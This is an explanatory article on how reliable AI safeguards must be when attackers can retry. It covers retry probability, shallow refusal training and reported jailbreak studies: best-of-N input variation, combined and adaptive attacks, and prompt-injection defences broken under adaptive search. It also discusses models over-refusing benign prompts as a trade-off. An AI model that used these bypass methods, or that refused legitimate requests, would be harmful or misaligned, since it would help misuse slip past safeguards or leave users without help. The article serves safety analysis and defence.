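# The one-success asymmetry: how reliable AI safeguards must be when an attacker needs a single bypass

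## What the one-success asymmetry is and when it holds

Companies that offer large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. They can also send the same words in a new conversation, because a model generates its answers partly at random and may reply differently. If the thousandth attempt gets a full answer, the 999 earlier refusals haven't kept the attacker from getting help. The one-success asymmetry is that the defender must stop every attempt because the attacker needs only one to succeed.

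If a safeguard has a fixed chance of failing on each attempt, however small, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly get through eventually, which can make safeguards look hopeless. Computer security specialists have argued over the same imbalance for decades, and some think it is overrated. Who is right in a given case depends on what the attacker loses by failing, what they gain by succeeding, and who learns from each outcome.

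### Safeguards, jailbreaks and success rates

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a capable model from helping with serious harm. *Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A company can also add *classifiers*, separate models or probes that screen inputs, outputs or whole exchanges and can block them. A *flag* is the record made when a safeguard classes an exchange as suspicious, whether or not it also blocks the exchange. A flag or block on a harmless request is a *false positive*, and too many of these hurt ordinary users. Staff can also look for attack patterns across many exchanges or accounts, which is called *batch-level monitoring*, and they can close accounts.

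A *jailbreak*, or bypass, is an input that gets a safeguarded model to give help it should refuse. Some jailbreaks work for one request but fail for the next. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker does not have to find a new one for each request. *Best-of-N* is a cruder attack in which the attacker tries many variations of one request and keeps any that work.

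Researchers report the results of repeated attempts as the *attack success rate at N* (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests that a model answers at least once within N attempts each. A success rate is hard to interpret without its N, because a model that answers few harmful requests on the first attempt can answer many within a thousand. The narrower *elicitation probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to a given input shows the unwanted behaviour.

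Neither number measures harm, which depends on *uplift*, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from the AI system over other available means. A company can argue that the remaining risk is tolerable by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

### The basic formula

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case the attacker has at least one success:

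P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a safeguard fails on average once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), which most people would call reliable. The attacker's chance of at least one success is 50% after about 693 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and more than 99.99% after 10,000. The chance after 1,000 attempts is below 100%, even though the attacker can expect one success on average, because some runs of 1,000 contain two or three successes and others contain none.

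| Chance of success per attempt (illustrative) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because, when p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of N and p. Reducing p tenfold therefore lets the defender face only ten times as many attempts at the same risk.

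A defender will usually want to start from an acceptable total risk and work out how reliable the safeguard must be. To keep the total risk over N attempts at or below R, the chance of a bypass on each attempt, p, must be no higher than 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N), which is close to R/N when R is small. Holding the total risk to 1% over 10,000 attempts requires p of about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the example. If the company is concerned about whether anyone succeeds, N must include everyone's attempts. Ten thousand attempts might come from one person running a program or from a thousand people trying ten times each.

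### The asymmetry in security

The best-known statement of the idea comes from terrorism. In October 1984 the Irish Republican Army bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was staying for her party's conference. The bomb killed five people but missed Thatcher. In a statement reprinted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), the IRA said that it had been unlucky but had to be lucky only once, whereas Thatcher would have to be lucky always. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* quotes the same statement and reports that the police traced the man who had hidden the bomb 24 days before it went off, and that he went to prison. The IRA could try again, but it had lost a member because of the failed attempt.

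In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrates the same idea with numbers. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find, on average. Paddy, an IRA man who wants to break into a British Army computer, has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. Paddy finds about one bug in the first year. Anderson estimates that Brian finds 100,000 and so has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's.

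Those two figures are ten times too high for the inputs. Ten million hours of testing yield about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so Brian, the defender, has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. The error makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is. The defender almost certainly misses the attacker's bug even with ten thousand times the effort, because "different testers find different bugs".

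Anderson considers three possible ways around the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only one bug in a hundred affects security, but then Paddy needs only a hundred volunteers. Engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, though Anderson doubts that software vendors will accept the inconvenience to developers. Or a single repair could remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might for a whole family of memory errors. This last possibility matters most for what follows because it means a defender need not always find bugs one at a time.

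By the end of that decade, the imbalance was known as the defender's dilemma. *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015), from the policy research institute RAND Corporation, models what cyberattacks cost organisations, and part of the model uses the formula above, with N counting machines instead of the chatbot example's retries. In the model, an attacker tries every computer and device on a network, the chances are independent, and the network's edge holds only if every machine repels the attack. The chance that the edge holds is therefore the product of each machine's chance of repelling the attack. The effect of size is just as steep as in the chatbot example, with the edge holding in 89% of small organisations, 71% of medium-sized ones, 36% of large ones and 5% of very large ones.

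The researchers calculated these percentages with a model, using inputs they chose to look plausible rather than measured data. The formula is sensitive to how the number of machines grows with the number of employees. When Libicki and colleagues made the two grow in proportion, either the small organisations came out invulnerable or the large ones came out defenceless, so they made the number of machines grow more slowly.

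### The intruder's dilemma

An attacker who breaches the edge of a network still has to reach their target, which gives the defender more chances to detect them. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) granted that an intruder needs to exploit only one machine to get in, but argued that the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to start a response. An intruder who spreads further leaves more signs, so larger break-ins are more likely to be detected. This depends on how much of the network the defender can see, which Bejtlich admitted is often outside the security team's control.

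*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine standard arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. The first list includes "Attackers only need one success", and the second includes "Attackers must penetrate all defenses". Both can be true, because an attacker must get past the firewall, the antivirus software and the anomaly detection within a single campaign, where a misstep at any of them can end it, but can then run the campaign again. Suppose a campaign faces three independent defences and has a one in ten chance of passing each. Its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, but an attacker who runs a thousand such campaigns has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

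Little of the intruder's dilemma carries over to a single attempt on a chatbot. A network intruder has to stay, move around and carry data out. Someone attacking a chatbot needs one exchange to get past the safeguards, and the attack is over when the answer arrives. Lohn observes that a single flaw is more often enough where a service gives users direct access to its core systems, which fairly describes a public chatbot. A month after the first post, Bejtlich conceded a related limit in TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009): the shorter the intrusion and the less data it takes, the harder it is to detect. Bejtlich found some comfort in this, since a brief theft of little data does little damage. This is less reassuring if the attacker wanted only a few pages of text, and a company that discovers the exchange the next day cannot take the answer back.

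The dilemma is stronger across many attempts, because each refused request is another chance for the attacker to be detected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt carries a 1% chance of detection and that one detection ends the attack. The attacker has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts undetected, and about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000. Against a safeguard with p = 0.001, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of success, so this one will most likely be caught first. That result depends on detection actually ending the attack, which in turn depends on how well the company's account bans keep attackers from returning.

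### What the formula assumes

The formula holds if the attacker can retry without penalty, one success is enough, attempts are independent, and the defender learns nothing from failed attempts. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the resulting error can favour either the attacker or the defender.

The security researcher Dan Guido objected early to the assumption that retries are free. In *C2* (2014), a post to a security mailing list, he argued that attackers also face trade-offs, because they have limited resources and cannot invest equally in every way in. (Guido was promoting a product built on this idea.) Libicki and colleagues make a similar point about criminals, who weigh the effort of a break-in against the gain and may leave a hard target alone. They add that this reasoning fails against a determined state intelligence service, which a system can keep out only if it is close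 to impenetrable. Lohn thinks a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm, unless it gives away methods or infrastructure. A failure can even help the attacker if a refusal reveals where the safeguard's limits are.

Whether one success is enough depends on the project. A person who needs a single fact is done after one answer, but a long technical project may need many answers, and some of them may be wrong. If the attacker in the example needs ten separate successes at p = 0.001, the chance of getting them within 1,000 attempts drops from 63% to about one in ten million, though it rises to 54% within 10,000 attempts. Deadlines also help the defender. Lohn points out that a few successful defences may suffice if they delay the attacker until a crisis has passed. A universal jailbreak helps the attacker, because whoever finds it can reuse it for every later question and share it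 with others.

The calculation depends most heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. This assumption fails in the defender's favour when a model that refuses a request once will always refuse it, because repeating the request then adds nothing. More generally, an average chance of success can hide large differences between requests. Independence also fails when each attempt builds on the last, which favours the attacker. A thought experiment by Lohn shows how much the assumption can matter. A strong defending AI finds and closes a million weaknesses, while a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker probably holds at least one weakness that the defender missed. If the stronger system instead finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has no weakness left to exploit, and making a thousand attempts gives it no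 better chance than making one.

The last assumption is that p stays constant as the defender observes attempts. In practice, a defender who notices a failed attack can study it and fix the flaw, perhaps along with a family of similar ones, as with Anderson's compiler. But Libicki and colleagues warn that some patches introduce new flaws, and they cite a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras, which found that the number of attacks using previously unknown software flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after the flaws were disclosed. Attackers learned of the flaws from the announcements, and many users were slow to install the patches. A company that runs a model on its own servers can avoid that delay by changing its safeguards for every user at once, but a hasty change can still open a new gap or block harmless requests.

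## Why refusal training leaves a chance of failure

The chance p that a single attempt succeeds depends first on how the model learned to refuse. Refusal training can make p very small for most requests, but it works by changing probabilities and can only correct failures that appear during training.

### How training shifts the probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. It then adds that token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

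Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of existing text. The resulting *base model* has little tendency to refuse anything. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small base models, one from Meta's Llama 2 family and one from Google's Gemma family. The Llama model gave harmful answers to 69% of them and the Gemma model to 85%.

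Refusal training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with the desired answers, which are refusals when the request is harmful. This makes refusals to harmful requests more probable and, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, makes compliance less probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely and poorly graded ones less likely. The versions of the two models trained this way gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the same instructions.

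Neither stage deletes the harmful answer. The standard function for converting scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every answer keeps some probability. Many services discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, or always take the most likely one, which makes some answers impossible for a given input. But a different input changes the probabilities and may bring such an answer back. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, points out that people query models billions of times a day, so even very unlikely outputs will occur.

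A perfect test score doesn't rule out such outputs. If the 330 instructions were a random sample of harmful requests, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%.

### Why rare failures survive training

Reinforcement learning corrects only the answers a model produces during training. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of request once in a million times, and that training includes 100,000 answers to that kind of request. There is about a 90% chance that the harmful answer never appears, in which case training never penalizes it. As harmful answers become rarer, further training has fewer of them to correct.

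The variety of possible inputs is a larger problem than the randomness in sampling outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens, and no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Developers rely on the model to generalise by refusing requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training data, which it usually does. But an input that looks unlike anything in that data may fall outside the pattern the model has learned, even if a person would immediately see that it makes the same harmful request.

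Developers also collect known jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. This lowers the average failure rate by helping against those jailbreaks and close variants. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of attack, each of which succeeds half the time. Training that completely fixes 990 of them cuts the average success rate from 50% to 0.5%, but someone who finds one of the other ten still succeeds half the time. An attacker will keep using whatever works rather than draw inputs at random from the developer's test set. Anderson's argument about software bugs applies here too, because the defender may not have fixed the flaw that a particular attacker finds.

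Refusals can also disappear between versions of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of OpenAI's flagship model before its release in November 2026. With the biological classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request on a benchmark made up entirely of hazardous biological tasks, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and by November 6 OpenAI had supplied an updated variant, evidently retrained, that refused 100%. Every variant with full production safeguards blocked the task, so ordinary users would also have had to get past the classifiers to exploit the lapse.

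### Refusals that depend on the opening words

In the models that Qi and colleagues studied, refusal training had mostly changed how answers begin. The trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and the trained Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The researchers also had the base models, which had no refusal training, complete answers that began with a refusal phrase. The Llama base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and the Gemma base model's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. These models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually continue to decline. A developer can therefore get most of the visible benefit of refusal training by making the model more likely to open with a refusal phrase.

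To see whether real training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the trained and base models assigned at each token position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained models behaved rather like the base models, and their chance of producing harmful content rose from near zero to over 50% as the harmful opening grew longer.

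Both stages of training teach a model to refuse at the start of an answer, but rarely to stop partway through a harmful one. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalizes that part.

The chance of a harmful answer, p, is the product of two factors: the chance that the answer opens without a refusal, and the chance that it turns harmful after such an opening. With illustrative values of 1 in 1,000 and 50%, p is 1 in 2,000. Training that lowers only the first factor leaves the second at 50%, so if anything prevents the opening refusal, including bad luck in sampling, the answer still turns harmful half the time. If deeper training cut the second factor to 5%, p would fall to 1 in 20,000,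 and only 1 in 20 answers that opened without a refusal would turn harmful.

### Whether some input always works

Better training might remove the gaps described so far. But in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, if a model still has a tendency towards a bad behaviour, however small, some input will bring that behaviour out.

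The proof treats the model as a mixture of two components, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. The ill-behaved component has a starting weight α, which good training makes tiny. Text in the input changes the weights by Bayes' rule: if a sentence is more probable under the ill-behaved component than under the other, reading it raises that component's weight. The second important quantity, β, measures how distinct the components are. For suitable text, each sentence adds at least β on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component. These odds start near α, so after about log(1/α)/β sentences they are even, and from then on the ill-behaved component takes over. The full theorem guarantees an input of length

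(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where length is in sentences and ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the ill-behaved component.

The length of the guaranteed input grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making α much smaller helps the defender little. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30, so α is between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. They estimate that β is between 5 and 20. With ε set at 0.01 for illustration, the guaranteed input is between about one and seven sentences long. Making α another million times smaller would add fewer than three sentences.

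The theorem also covers conversations. If the model refuses early on, its refusal becomes part of the text it reads next and adds weight to the well-behaved component, so the attacker needs more text than in a single input. Attempts in the same conversation are therefore not independent, and in this case the dependence helps the defender until the attacker starts a new conversation.

The theorem assumes that a model's ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved whatever the input, and that it remains distinguishable from the well-behaved component as the text gets longer. The fact that every answer has a non-zero probability doesn't establish either assumption, so the common summary of the theorem, that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be elicited, is too broad. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into such components, so Wolf and colleagues used a specially trained model in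 place of the ill-behaved one in their experiments. The results followed the theory fairly well. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model changed its behaviour after about three sentences, as predicted. But the experiments tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are attitudes. Getting correct technical help on a weapon also requires a model capable of producing the right answer.

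For real attackers, the largest gap is that the theorem proves a short input exists but doesn't give them a way to find it. The proof constructs the input using access to the ill-behaved component. Outsiders lack that access, and anyone who had a capable model that freely gave harmful help would hardly need to jailbreak another. The theorem doesn't estimate how many attempts a search would take or what it would cost. It also covers only the model, not whether a classifier would catch the exchange or the company would close the account. It is a good reason not to expect refusal training to reach p = 0 for every input, but it is little help in estimating the p that a particular attacker faces.

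Wolf and colleagues conjecture that refusal training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out on purpose. Their estimate of β was five times higher for the chat model than for its base model, but the conjecture deserves more testing to see whether this holds generally.

### What a refusal rate on direct requests measures

A model can refuse nearly all harmful requests when asked directly and still comply with nearly all of them when someone tries to bypass its safeguards. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for the research organisation FAR.AI. The company's Kimi website presents K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. When the researchers asked directly for help with chemical,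 biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they used a technique for bypassing its safeguards, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The same technique worked in every threat domain they tested, which makes it a universal jailbreak.

This model is well trained by the standard of direct requests. At a 0.3% failure rate, a person making independent direct requests would need about 231 attempts for an even chance of getting a harmful answer, while a person with the jailbreak would usually need one. The 99.4% figure can't be predicted from the 0.3% figure because they describe different sets of inputs. The 0.3% is an average over requests much like the examples in refusal training, where a model should do best, whereas the 99.4% is the result for an input that somebody chose because it worked.

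The refusal rate for direct requests is still useful. Many people who might misuse a model will ask once or twice and give up, and a model that refused less often would help more of them. But that rate is the wrong one to use in the formula for a persistent attacker. There, p has to come from tests in which skilled people try to break the model, and even then it holds only for the attacks they thought of. The 99.4% is the highest figure in the FAR.AI test, and it describes one model under one attack.

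### The price of stricter training

A developer could lower p by training the model to refuse anything remotely suspicious, but the model would then also refuse more legitimate requests, because many of them look like harmful ones. A toxicology student and a poisoner may type the same question, and the model has only the text to go on, so training it to refuse the poisoner more often also makes it more likely to refuse the student.

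A refusal rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the model answers. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The index combines both measures, because a model that refused everything would come first on refusals alone. It gives refusals more weight, on the grounds that it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

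Biology tests from autumn 2026 show that a model that refuses nearly all hazardous prompts can also leave many acceptable ones unanswered. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular runs of a benchmark of 542 specialist-written prompts, some hazardous and others benign or borderline. On October 29, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the others. A week later it answered 56.7% of the others, while its refusals of hazardous prompts barely changed. By contrast, Grok 4.7 answered 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%.

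These figures cover each model together with the classifiers around it, and SecureBio traces both changes to blocks imposed from outside the model, so we can't tell from them how much of the over-refusal came from training. An earlier result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro better separates the model's own refusals from classifier blocks. When all its refusals came from the model itself, it refused 46% of the hazardous prompts. On a later run it refused 74%, almost entirely through classifier blocks, and in those reruns the models' scores on harmless prompts held steady. The improvement in Opus 5.5 also came without any visible loss on hazardous prompts. So a developer whose safeguard is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can improve safety or usefulness without reducing the other. If the safeguard gets no better at telling them apart, though, lowering p means refusing more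 people who meant no harm.

### Deeper refusals and reasoning before answering

Several methods try to make refusal less dependent on the opening words. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, a pattern that people seldom write. The resulting models often held up better against several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changes the training process by dividing it into stages. It compares this method with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Across three models, the staged method suppressed the text of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. The effect lasted well into the answer, with average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of 9.0, compared with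 3.3 for the standard method. However, the researchers measured this on 200 unsafe answers of the same kind as the training data, so the threefold gain may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

Another approach is to check again while the answer is being written. Partway through an answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and reads the model's internal state at that marker. Harmful and harmless answers are much easier to tell apart there than at the ordinary words of the answer, and they become easier to tell apart as the answer goes on. A model's internal state can therefore provide a usable signal that it is giving harmful help even while it continues to give it. Acting on that signal takes a classifier, so the method goes beyond refusal training.

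Reasoning models offer a different remedy. They write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them to consider the rules as they do so. OpenAI described one such method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. The developer gives a model its written safety policy and has it reason about how the policy applies to various requests. A grader selects the good examples, and the developer trains the model on them with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy. A model trained this way can apply a general rule to a request unlike any of its examples, and it can weigh the request before it writes the first word of its answer. It is also more likely to recognise a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

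The model also generates its reasoning at random, under the influence of the input, so the reasoning can go wrong too. More reasoning seems to help. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that when the company's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini used more computation before answering, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, though with important exceptions. Another way to use computation is to generate several answers and show the user only the best-behaved one. Wolf and colleagues prove that, on their assumptions, choosing from n answers adds only log(n)/β sentences to the input length that guarantees a successful attack. With their estimates of β, generating a thousand answers instead of one would add less than a sentence and a half.

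Tests of current models still find failures. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, and those for Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% and 6.2%. The tracker doesn't separate the models' own refusals from other safeguards, so the rates for refusal training alone could be higher. If attempts were independent, a rate of 1.4% would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in about 49 attempts.

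## What repeated attempts achieve in experiments

Researchers can measure what repeated attempts achieve by making them and counting how many requests get an answer, which doesn't require assuming that the attempts are independent. In the best-known experiment, models from 2024 answered between 50% and 95% of a set of harmful requests within 10,000 attempts per request. Recent models do much better in most tests, but the improvement depends on how the attacker chooses each attempt and how many attempts the test allows.

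### The best-of-N experiment

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) put each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, to a model up to 10,000 times. Each attempt was a new random variation of the request, changed slightly enough that a person could still understand it. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and attempts at a request stopped after the first apparent success. The researchers then read every answer GPT-4o had marked as a success and rejected those that gave no real help.

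They counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. They judged most of the successes to be thorough. Still, a relevant answer doesn't necessarily give the attacker any uplift.

When the researchers made each of the 159 requests once, in plain words, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one (0.6%) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. When they tried up to 10,000 variations of each request, Claude complied with 78% of the requests, Gemini with 50%, and GPT-4o with 89%.

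| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Cost at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

The early attempts achieved far more per dollar than the later ones. Against GPT-4o, the first 100 cost about $9, including grading, and reached a 49% success rate. The other 9,900 cost another $857 and added 39 percentage points. Requests that were hard to get past one model also tended to be hard to get past the others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

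The attack also worked on images and sound. With up to 7,200 variations, success rates ranged from 25% to 88% for requests presented as images and from 59% to 87% for spoken ones. Images were less effective than text against the same model. With the same number of variations, GPT-4o answered 56% of the image requests and 87% of the text requests.

One of the targets was a small Llama model with *circuit breakers*, a defence that trains a model's internal processing to break down when it starts to produce harmful content. The attack succeeded on 52% of the requests, compared with 94% for a closely related Llama model without the defence. Reasoning helped less, according to figures that one of the researchers gave in the comments on the forum post *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. After 3,000 samples, the success rate was 69.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and closer to 90% for GPT-4o mini.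 The version of the paper that Hughes and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference adds o1 to the models that the attack could break.

Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the percentages don't show what an attacker would achieve today. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The experiment also tested models more than the services around them, since the researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because an attacker would do the same.

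### Where the gains come from

An attacker who keeps trying may get lucky with the random sampling or find a version of the input that the model handles badly. They can also combine repetition with another attack. Hughes and colleagues tested separately how much each of these contributes.

To measure the effect of luck alone, researchers sent each request, unchanged, 500 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models each answered between roughly 3% and 19% of the requests at least once. When the researchers instead sent 500 variations of each request, the models answered between 24% and 68%. This was 3.5 times as many as with unchanged requests for two of the models and 22 times as many for the third.

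They also set the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so that the model nearly always picked the most likely token. Repeating an unchanged request then gained very little, but the success rate of the varied text attack fell by only 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from varying the input, which occasionally makes a harmful answer the most likely one.

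The successful inputs did not work reliably, however. When the researchers resent each one 100 times, the text models gave harmful answers only about 30% of the time on average, from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So best-of-N mostly finds inputs that are more likely to elicit a harmful answer, which is enough for someone who needs one answer but well short of a universal jailbreak.

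*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) counts new variations of a request separately from repeated answers to the same variation. In its mathematical model, a second answer to the same variation of a hard request helps the attacker about as much as a new variation, and repeats become less useful only as they accumulate. Biroli fitted the mathematical model to open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by altering their internal representation of the input, which outsiders cannot do to a commercial service.

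Combining best-of-N with a second attack saved the most attempts. The second attack that Hughes and colleagues chose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked on 6.3% of the requests by itself. The combination reached a 74% success rate in 274 attempts, whereas best-of-N alone needed about 6,000. A developer who tests attacks only one at a time would miss this reduction.

### Blind sampling and adaptive search

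Best-of-N is a blind attack, meaning that it doesn't use earlier refusals to choose later variations, so its ten-thousandth variation is no better chosen than its first. In an *adaptive* attack, a person or program uses each response to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise as the attack goes on.

Attacks can succeed much more often when they learn from earlier attempts. Circuit breakers still protected 48% of the requests after 10,000 blind attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked the same defence with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to improve on its earlier attempts. The attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they used.

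That study covered 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, which trains the model to resist planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a standard test to 96% under adaptive attack. The study also tested four filters that screen text for attacks, and the adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

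Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences. On the scenarios where they compared the participants with an automated search, the participants collectively broke every defence, while the search succeeded 69% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, because the study was not meant to measure the resources such an attack requires. The search against the filters could also see each filter's confidence score, which the operator of a public service has no reason to reveal. An attacker who sees only refusals has less information to work with. Still, the results are a strong reason to distrust any success rate measured with a fixed list of attacks, however long.

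More recent models resist both fixed and adaptive attacks better, but adaptive attacks still succeed much more often. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, written for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults to malware. Six fixed templates, used without feedback, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. On Opus 4.8, the six templates together succeeded for at most about 1% of the requests. In the adaptive search, another AI model rewrote each request in response to the target's answers, with no human expert involved. It succeeded for 8.5% of the requests on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1.

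More than half of the search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step, and Franco concludes that further steps gain the attacker little. However, the search was only three steps deep, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who takes a thousand steps.

Franco also tried an attack that rewrites each request once, with no feedback. It worked on 0.4% of the requests for Fable 5 but on 7.6% for Fable 5.1, the newer model. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, a company can't assume that a new version is as hard to break as the last one.

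### How grading errors add up

All of these rates depend on a person or a program deciding which answers were harmful, and false successes accumulate over repeated attempts as real ones do. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly marks one refusal in a thousand as a success. After 1,000 attempts at each request, the test will record a jailbreak for about 63% of the requests, and after 10,000, for nearly all of them.

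Hughes and colleagues read the apparent successes themselves, which removes this error but introduces a smaller one. By the time a person rejected a false success, the program had already stopped trying that request, although a later attempt might have worked. The researchers say this is why some models' success rates, including Claude 3 Opus's, level off after many attempts. Opus was slightly easier to break than GPT-4o mini at 100 attempts and slightly harder at 10,000, but the early stops may be the only reason for this reversal.

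Franco had five models from different companies regrade each apparent success and counted only those that at least four of them judged harmful. This left 15.5% of the apparent successes for one type of adaptive attack on Opus 4.8 and 93.8% for the adaptive search on Fable 5.1. Relying on the first grader alone would have overstated the number of successes more than sixfold in the first case and by about 7% in the second.

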